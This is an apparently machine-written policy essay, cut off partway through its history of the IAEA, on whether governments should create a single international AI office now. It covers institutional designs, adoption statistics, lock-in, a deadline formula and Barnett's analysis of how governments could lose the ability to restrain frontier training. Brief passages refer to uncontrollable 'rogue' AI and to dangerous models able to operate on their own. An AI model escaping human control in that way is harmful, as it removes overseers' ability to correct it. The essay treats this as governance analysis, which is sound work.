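# Should a single international office for AI be created now?

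## The proposal for one world AI office, and why its supporters say it cannot wait

"International office for AI" is a working name for a single organisation, open to every state, with a general mandate over artificial intelligence. Scholars, companies and campaigners have proposed many such bodies, often under names like International AI Organization or International AI Agency. These names don't reliably indicate what powers a body would have. Two quite different designs use versions of the first name, and at least three use versions of the second.

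Most binding rules on AI come from national governments and the European Union. Supporters of an international office think this leaves a gap, because the companies, the models and the harms all cross borders. Some also say governments must start building the office at once, because within about twenty years AI will be part of nearly everything people use and too deeply embedded to regulate. Whether governments should hurry and whether they need a single office are separate questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the other. History helps with the question of urgency, since there are records of when governments created international bodies for other technologies, including nuclear energy and deep-sea mining.

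### What an office could have the power to do

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, some of which, such as joint research, have little to do with control. For the question of timing, the important difference is how much authority states would have to give up. By that measure, the proposals fall into three rough grades: collecting evidence, setting standards, and inspecting or licensing.

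The proposed Global AI Observatory is a clear example of an office that would only collect evidence, with no power to forbid anything. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, presented it as a step the world could agree on immediately and a precondition for more serious regulation later. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of important AI systems, maintain shared data, run working groups on AI's effects in critical areas, help countries with legislation and publish an annual report. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, outlined a similar Commission on Frontier AI, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

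The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the climate panel. They also report the objection that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

Olivia Erdélyi, then at the University of Siegen, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, proposed an early design for a standard-setting office in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would give governments, industry and academics a common forum and set international standards. Much of their argument concerns whether those standards should be hard or soft law. Hard law is precise, binds the parties, and gives a third party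 the job of interpreting and enforcing it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects.

After working through six trade-offs, they thought an organisation with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce would suit AI better in the long run than an informal one, because violations will be hard to detect and states will have strong incentives to cheat. But they did not expect states to agree to such a body while its purpose and membership were still unclear. So their organisation would start by issuing non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, with no inspections or punishments, and might acquire harder powers later. They wanted to act quickly because governments would otherwise develop separate policies that "may be hard to rescind without political damage".

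In a revised version of the paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) partly retreated from this position. By then the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had set up an AI policy observatory, UNESCO had begun work on AI ethics, and other initiatives were under way. They still wanted a single lead agency, but now thought it would be counterproductive to create a new one as long as one of these existing efforts could take on the role.

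Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, have more recently advocated the same grade. Both took part in the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Their newspaper article, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), appeared in July 2026 as governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency but did not supply one. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing, incident reporting and monitoring, help governments strengthen their own regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall write that it would not license every model, which leaves open whether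 it might license some.

Chesterman had earlier proposed a more powerful agency of the same name. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, that version had graduated enforcement, a red line against AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable, and a forensic capability for tracing who was responsible for "rogue" AI. The 2026 list of tasks contains no enforcement. Chesterman and Hall instead ask for an early start. A coalition of committed states could begin without waiting for unanimity, so the office would not be global at first. They think the United States and China are both indispensable in the long run, but would not let either hold up the process.

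Inspection would require much more of states. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The design relies on the fact that training frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large, visible data centres, and that only one to three companies worldwide can carry out many of the supply chain's steps. The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they had promised, then test remote monitoring by cryptographic means, and later conduct audits inside data centres. National regulators would still approve individual training runs. To give states a reason to join, a companion agreement would bar any country without a certified system of regulation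 from importing advanced chips. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less appealing if developers found ways to build frontier models without such concentrations of chips.

The campaign group PauseAI wants full licensing, with an agency that would approve both deployments and new training runs above a certain size, according to Maas and Villalobos's summary. Some people in the industry have also supported strong bodies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for AI" at the 2026 summit in New Delhi (Kalak 2026, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). In July he proposed a US-led forum in an article that Chesterman and Hall complained left out the United Nations.

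Some researchers doubt how much inspectors could achieve. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks an inspecting body would need access to the supply chain for computing hardware, to know where the biggest data centres were, and the right to enter them. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025) that even then, such a body would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

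A weaker office is easier to start but can do less. If the reason for haste is that AI will soon be too embedded to regulate, opening an observatory next year does not solve the problem. The office, or the governments that read its reports, would still have to gain authority over AI in time.

### Where "ambient" comes from

The idea of computing that fades into the surroundings predates present-day AI. In the late 1980s Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began work on what he called ubiquitous computing. In a 1991 article in *Scientific American*, he imagined rooms with more than a hundred small computers, so ordinary that people would use them without thinking about it. Around 2000 the electronics company Philips and the European Commission's research programmes took up the idea as "ambient intelligence". Their version put more weight on sensing, with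 rooms that would recognise who was in them and respond. In 2001 a Commission advisory group published scenarios of daily life with ambient intelligence in 2010. By 2010 people had smartphones, but they still had to take them out and look at them.

Ambient AI here means AI built into devices, services and infrastructure so thoroughly that people use it without choosing to or noticing. Freethink's *A personal assistant for everyone*, a typical current prediction, describes an average day "10 or 20 years" ahead, in which a necklace wakes its owner with a slight vibration and an assistant called Gabby tells them to stretch and drink some water. Twenty years is a guess, because similar predictions have expected change too soon. But AI has advanced quickly enough lately that it could also happen earlier.

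In *Why the Need for Governing Ambient Intelligence Has Never Been More Urgent* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, calls for action before ambient intelligence "slips beyond scrutiny". The article argues that people can hardly give meaningful consent to data collection when the device is in a wall, a chair or a jacket. Connected systems are also attractive targets for cyberattacks, which could compromise a whole community. And as the systems make more decisions, people may stop using their own judgment. Marwala wants binding standards in place of advisory codes, separate rules for fields such as health care and finance, and compulsory interoperability so that customers can change supplier.

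This is an opinion piece, and it gives no example of a technology that did escape scrutiny. Marwala calls for independent oversight bodies and for countries to align their rules, rather than for a single world office. He worries mainly that people will stop noticing AI, while the more common worry about embedded technology is that people will still notice it but find it too expensive to change. A labelling rule might address the first problem without helping with the second.

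The strongest designs for an office are also poorly suited to ambient AI. Belfield's inspectors would visit the few data centres where companies train frontier models. They would not inspect a thermostat, a hospital booking system or a necklace, and Belfield acknowledges that frontier AI is only part of the field. A supporter can reply that many everyday products depend on a few large models, so controlling the models indirectly controls the products. That is plausible for some risks, such as a model that helps people build weapons, but much less so for the privacy and consent problems Marwala describes, which depend on who installs a device and what it records.

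### The argument in four premises

The parts of the case for haste turn up in different places. Put in order, they run like this:

1. AI will be ambient within about twenty years.
2. Ambient technology is much harder to regulate than technology that people can still take or leave.
3. Global institutions take years to build.
4. The world needs one body with a general mandate over AI.

Therefore governments should begin to create that body now.

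The first premise rests on predictions like Freethink's and, to a lesser extent, on the fact that AI is already in wide use. The second appears in Marwala, and in a different form in the open letter reported by MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). In it, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and warned of increasing difficulty if they delayed. The letter asked for an agreement on limits rather than an office.

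Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts regulatory processes that take years with a technology that changes much faster. Belfield, who favours an agency, says that building it and its companion institutions may take years or decades. Supporters take this slowness as a reason to start now, but if the gap is wide enough, an early start will not close it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, lists among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" the view that AI development outruns any institutional response.

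Some supporters accept the problem and propose faster routes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to a first version of a UN-convened agency by 2028. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes leaving talks until later and having charitable foundations pay for a prototype whose staff would start work immediately. This provisional body could gather evidence and train people within months, but it would have no legal authority until governments granted it.

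Unlike the others, the fourth premise has nothing to do with time. Chesterman and Hall support it by pointing out that the large powers are all moving in different directions, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith gave much the same reason in 2018.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Years to build" could mean three years, and if AI becomes ambient in twenty, governments could wait seventeen years and still be in time. Showing that the office must be created now would require estimates of both periods. The conclusion also depends on the office ending up with real power, which a founding treaty does not guarantee, and on an early start doing no serious damage of its own. A well-known problem in technology policy casts doubt on that last assumption.

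### Why technologies become hard to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, governments can intervene early in a technology's life but cannot yet tell what its effects will be, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

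Economists and historians call it lock-in when earlier choices have made a technology or rule very hard to change. Lock-in has several causes, which tend to occur together.

Sunk cost is the most familiar of these. A hospital that has bought an AI system and trained its staff on it cannot get that money back. Money already spent should not affect the next decision, but the old system still works and costs little to keep, while a replacement costs the full price, so the new one has to be much better to justify a switch. The hospital also comes to depend on the system. Once it has cut the staff who did the scheduling, and the ambulance service has tied its software to the hospital's, nobody can turn the system off for a month while regulators decide what to do.

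By then, some people also profit from the way things are. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a concentrated stake in a rule have more reason to fight over it than consumers, who each stand to gain only a little. As the industry grows, more firms have such a stake, and they have more money to spend on the fight.

The remaining cause is standards, as household plugs illustrate. Countries settled on different designs as they wired their homes. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a sensible universal design in 1986, but this was decades too late, because homes already had incompatible sockets. Brazil and South Africa adopted versions of it, but most countries did not.

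The same example shows that the second premise, "too embedded to regulate", is too broad. Household electricity is about as embedded as a technology can be, yet governments set safety rules for wiring and ban dangerous appliances. Lock-in prevented a change to a common design, but it did not prevent regulation in general. How far the premise holds for AI depends on which feature of AI a government wants to control.

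Supporters of an early office tend to rely on the second half of the dilemma, which concerns entrenchment, but the first half weakens their case. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for an emerging technology risk freezing early assumptions into law, and a treaty is harder to amend than most national laws. An office that spent its first years writing binding rules for the AI of 2026 could itself create lock-in.

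Erdélyi and Goldsmith have a decent answer to this. Soft law is easy to revise, so states can use the early years to learn about the technology and each other before they commit to anything. Belfield's plan is similar, with national institutes testing models first and an international agency building on their findings. The drawback is that a soft-law office controls nothing while states are learning. Starting early in this way is most useful if the office can become a stronger body before AI is too hard to change, which again depends on timing.

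### A rule for the latest safe start

A simple subtraction makes the dates explicit. It needs three quantities. The regulatory window is the period in which governments can still regulate a technology at a cost they will accept. Founding time is the number of years from the first formal proposal of an institution to its legal existence. Empowering time is the number of years from legal existence to the institution's first effective control over the thing it was created to govern. Then:

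**latest safe start = year the window closes − founding time − empowering time**

Here "start" means the first formal proposal. Founding and empowering an organisation need separate entries because it can have a treaty, a headquarters and a director-general without controlling anything.

Take an invented case. The window for some use of AI closes in 2046, twenty years after 2026. An office takes four years to found and another ten to gain effective control. The latest safe start is 2046 − 4 − 10 = 2032, so governments that began in 2026 would have six years in hand. Changing one number at a time gives very different advice:

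| Window closes | Founding time | Empowering time | Latest safe start | Control arrives if work starts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 4 years | 10 years | 2032 | 2040, six years early |
| 2046 | 4 years | 25 years | 2017 | 2055, nine years late |
| 2036 | 4 years | 10 years | 2022 | 2040, four years late |

These figures are not estimates, but they show that the twenty-year premise alone cannot settle the matter, because the window closes in the same year in the first two rows and only the empowering time differs.

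If the date is in the past, an office built at the assumed pace would gain control too late. Governments would then need to build the office faster or keep the window open longer, rather than give up. A provisional body might help them build faster. Marwala's compulsory interoperability is one way to keep the window open, since a hospital that can change supplier has less to lose from a new rule.

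The rule is crude. It assumes a single closing date, but some uses of AI will become hard to regulate long before others. Nobody can know the date in advance, which is half of Collingridge's point. A disaster or a deal between large powers could shorten both durations. An office that only collects evidence has no empowering time to enter into the rule, because it never gains control of anything. Its value depends on whether governments act on its findings while they can still regulate AI.

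The result of the subtraction also does not depend on the number of bodies. If 2032 is the latest safe start for one general office, it is also the latest safe start for three specialised ones that take equally long to build. An existing organisation that took on the job, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggested in 2020, would skip most of the founding time. With the numbers in the first row and a founding time close to zero, the latest safe start would move from 2032 to about 2036.

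## How widely AI is already used, and what becomes harder to control as it spreads

Roughly a billion people use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. Few organisations seem to depend on it yet as they do on electricity. The first premise in the case for haste, that AI will be ambient within about twenty years, is therefore plausible, though AI is still some way from being ambient. The second premise, that ambient technology is much harder to regulate, is true of some of the controls governments might want. Other controls could disappear within a few years, regardless of how many people use AI.

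### Counting the users

The broadest worldwide estimate comes from Microsoft. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, about one percentage point more than in the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data. The share was 28.8% in the mostly rich countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The United States ranked 21st at 33.0%, while Singapore reached 64.3%.

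Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI use from anonymised usage data, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the count covers only selected AI websites and apps. It leaves out AI features inside other software, so the best available estimate of AI use misses most ambient AI.

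Surveys put the share of firms using AI anywhere from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau runs one of the most representative surveys. Every two weeks it sends about 200,000 businesses a questionnaire asking whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. The broader wording raised the result from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence".

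*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) tracks the results of that survey. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, asks firms a similar question. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with those of McKinsey, a consulting firm, and Ramp, a corporate card company that can see which businesses pay for AI.

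| Source | Share using AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | 24.6%, early October 2026 | US businesses of all sizes, any use in the past two weeks |
| US Census Bureau, from Willison | 40.7%, October 2026 | The same question, firms with 250 or more staff, average of six surveys |
| ONS | About 35%, June 2026 | UK firms with ten or more staff, at least one AI technology |
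| Ramp, from Benaich | 55.9%, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69%, published February 2026 | US, UK, German and Australian firms whose executives report active use |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | Nearly nine in ten, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion |

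The Census figure is the safest guide to AI use among businesses in general. Ramp's figure is based only on companies in its own data, and other companies may behave quite differently. Even so, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as covering "more than half of all businesses".

Counting firms understates how many workers AI reaches, because large employers use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of US firms in the winter of 2025–26, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some workers also use AI that their employers may not know about. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of respondents in a survey of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

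All the data series that cover several years show steady growth. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. In the United States, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, every US business would use AI in about nine years. Adoption usually levels off before it reaches everyone, but it could still grow a lot over twenty years.

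Firms' plans have also been a fair guide to their later use of AI so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and the October result was slightly higher, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Plans and results matched similarly in the first half of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

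Figures on governments are older and cruder. A July 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that eleven federal agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. The lists don't show which uses an agency could stop without trouble.

The closest figures on AI use in infrastructure cover whole sectors. In the Census survey, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026. This counts a dentist who drafts letters with AI the same as a hospital whose emergency department relies on it. Nobody appears to publish a comparable figure for power grids or water systems, which is a serious gap for arguments that AI is becoming embedded there.

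### Trying AI and depending on it

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) defines AI as infrastructure, rather than a tool, when people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. The Census Bureau's count of AI users includes both a hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with an AI system, which meets this test, and a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan once a fortnight, who does not.

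The limited evidence available suggests that most use is still shallow. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. British firms that have adopted AI use an average of only 1.6 AI tools, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of US businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 reported that AI had not changed their total employment. The share was almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

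Employment is a poor measure of dependence on AI, though. An accountancy firm can keep all its staff and still be unable to finish a tax return without its software. The averages also obscure the few firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI, and most of these survey answers date from early 2026 or before. A more useful survey would ask how long a business could keep operating if its AI systems stopped working.

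So AI is widespread but, for most organisations, still fairly easy to give up. How quickly that will change is a matter of dispute.

### Why two opposite forecasts can both be right

The best-known argument that change will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

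The argument depends on separating four steps that people often conflate. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn these into products, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. The last step is the slow one. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came only when they redesigned their factories around electric power and reorganised the work.

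Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because of caution and regulation. They note that many systems institutions use to predict people's behaviour, for example in criminal justice, still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. If they are right, twenty years could be too short for AI to become ambient in the parts of life that matter most.

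Two forecasting groups now expect highly capable AI sooner than they did before. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

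These dates are informed judgements, and they can shift a lot. Before the update, even the AI Futures author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is a narrow base for a forecast about the world. Still, it is direct evidence about AI speeding up research, which surveys of chatbot use in other jobs don't measure.

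Although the two camps disagree about much else, their claims that diffusion takes decades and that AI can replace top researchers in 2027 are compatible. A laboratory could own a system that does research better than its staff while the average hospital still uses fax machines. How long governments have to write rules on medical AI, hiring software or classroom chatbots depends on how fast these tools spread. If governments might want to slow or stop the training of more powerful systems, the time they have depends on how fast a few companies make progress.

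The deadlines are partly linked, because AI that does excellent research could also make products that spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a hospital's safety checks, budget and lawyers would still slow adoption. That is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which can adopt their own tools immediately and have strong reasons to do so.

### Controls that governments could lose first

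*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most systematic account of the earlier deadline. Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe that the risks were unacceptable. The paper concerns "catastrophically dangerous" models, including those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either.

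Barnett assumes a plan under which states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would also gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and let one another verify all this. People could keep using existing AI.

The plan targets training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but one small cluster can run it. The finished model is a large file. The leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap external drive. Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model exists, a state might never be able to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

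Barnett identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Developers spread training over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training |
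| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI or strongly support it; the balance of power between states changes | |

Societal dependence, the worry behind the second premise, appears in the middle column beside the spread of untracked chips. Barnett explains it much as other writers explain lock-in. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Barnett also expects dependence to worsen the effects of creating dangerous models, releasing them, and AI companies' growing influence. But dependence would obstruct this plan less than might be expected, because nobody would have to give up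 the AI they already use.

The five entries in the last column all concern knowledge or files: a better algorithm, a new method, or a model that exists and can be copied. None of them depends on AI being widely used. A single company with no customers could train a dangerous model, and it would then be too late to prevent it.

Better algorithms alone could make some controls unworkable well before AI is ambient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, and the chips and the length of the training run stay the same, one chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the slow rate (3^10.5 is roughly 100,000) and after less than three years at the fast rate. That would happen in about 2037 at the slow rate, nine years before 2046, and in about 2029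 at the fast rate. Limits on training would stop working before then, since inspectors cannot watch every small cluster. This is only an illustration, because neither rate need hold for so long and the model may not be dangerous.

There are good reasons to question how reliable the paper is. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements and don't follow a scoring method. The definition of a dangerous model is also so broad that someone reading it strictly might apply it to models already on sale, in which case the window has closed, while someone reading it loosely might think such a model is still far off.

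The advice on timing is also weaker than it looks, because the uncertainty behind it would have justified acting in 2020 and will justify it in 2035. Barnett accepts that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know before training a model what it will be able to do, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early to be safe. Trends that people can measure, such as the fast-growing number of AI chips in smaller countries, are better evidence for urgency.

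Narayanan and Kapoor reject the aim of keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they think is hard to enforce and concentrates power. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks. Barnett's analysis matters much less to a government that takes this view. Barnett concedes that it also matters much less for regulatory systems that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own reports.

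Even on Barnett's assumptions, most of the urgent work doesn't require a single international office. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies report what their models can do. The international part could start as an agreement between the United States and China, and each would bring in its allies.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend similar preparation but don't propose restricting AI development yet. They want governments to gain information-gathering powers, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models before release, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies very little.

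### Regulating AI that people already use

Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. On November 11, 2026, California barred the taxis from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including where California has no authority, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

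California could act quickly because driverless cars there already need permits, one company controls the whole fleet, and passengers have other ways to travel. If driverless lorries instead carried most of the state's food and the human drivers had taken other jobs, ordering the lorries off the freeways would empty supermarket shelves within days. The state could still do it, but officials would need a much stronger reason.

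The two largest US school districts also acted late. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT launched, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026).

Of the recent examples, the school districts' rules come closest to the problem of ambient AI. The rules were still easy to pass, but they may not be easy to apply. A school can block a chatbot's website on its own computers. It has more trouble when the same functions are built into the word processor that students need for their essays, and it has no control over a phone at home.

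The European Union, by contrast, passed its rules early and then hesitated to apply them. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In the spring of 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that safety law already covers.

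The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2025 that the Act, which took more than three years to pass, would be difficult to amend. Lawmakers then quickly supported an amendment, but it moved the Act in the direction large European companies had asked for.

A delay like this can do lasting damage because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The later the duties begin, the more systems are exempt, and some may stay in use for many years.

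It was still possible to act in all of these cases. California and the school districts acted on AI that many people were already using, and the EU's lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date if they had been willing to accept the complaints. But the European case shows that acting becomes harder as AI spreads, since thousands of companies would have had to change what they do, and legislators chose to wait.

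Governments can no longer recall open models that are already on the internet, and they could not do so even if only a few hundred people had downloaded them. They can still prosecute a company that uses such a model illegally.

The timing rule therefore needs at least two deadlines for AI. Governments could probably still regulate how hospitals, schools and taxi firms use AI in the 2040s, though it would be harder than today. If the faster forecasts are right, limits on training would have to be working by about 2030. An office that took fourteen years to found and empower would still be in time to regulate use, but it would then be ten years too late to limit training.

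## Nuclear energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1946 to 1997

People who want a strong international office for AI, including some senior UN figures, usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments founded it less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. But it took another twelve and a half years for a treaty to require countries without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material. The agency was almost forty years old before it had good ways to find material that a country had hidden.

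David Fischer tells most of this story in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. He helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and then worked there for more than twenty years, so the book is well informed and mostly sympathetic to the agency.

### The Baruch Plan and why Stalin refused it

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and no country had a nuclear power station. That March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone was not enough if governments ran their own nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or control every plant that could make material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would destroy its bombs once the authority was working.

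The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His main addition was a demand for "immediate and certain" penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council. The earlier plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

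The Soviet Union objected to the loss of the veto and to the order of the steps. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority was running, while every other country gave up the chance to build its own. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out controls.

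Stalin also wanted the bomb, and had launched a crash programme to build it in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection under the Security Council. They did so after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. They may not have expected a deal, however. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up building a bomb.

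The commission approved Baruch's proposals on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But it could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. By the end of 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the commission had met 200 times and given up.

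Maas (2024) uses this episode in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* to argue that windows of opportunity matter, since the plan's failure led to decades of delay. The delay was real, but it is doubtful that there was a window. The proposal came less than a year after Hiroshima, about as early as was possible, and it failed because the Soviet Union was behind the United States and did not want to stay there. Fischer doubts that Stalin would have accepted even the friendlier approaches that some American officials and scientists had recommended.

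### Atoms for Peace, 1953 to 1957

After 1946 the United States tried to keep its lead through secrecy and uranium purchases. Congress banned the sharing of nuclear information, even for industrial use. The United States, Britain and Canada together bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Some American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Britain followed in 1952.

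On December 8, 1953, Eisenhower offered the UN General Assembly a different approach, which became known as Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and bomb material to a new agency, which would store it and share it out for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped that these contributions would gradually shrink the arsenals. He also saw an advantage in being able to start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue that had defeated Baruch's plan.

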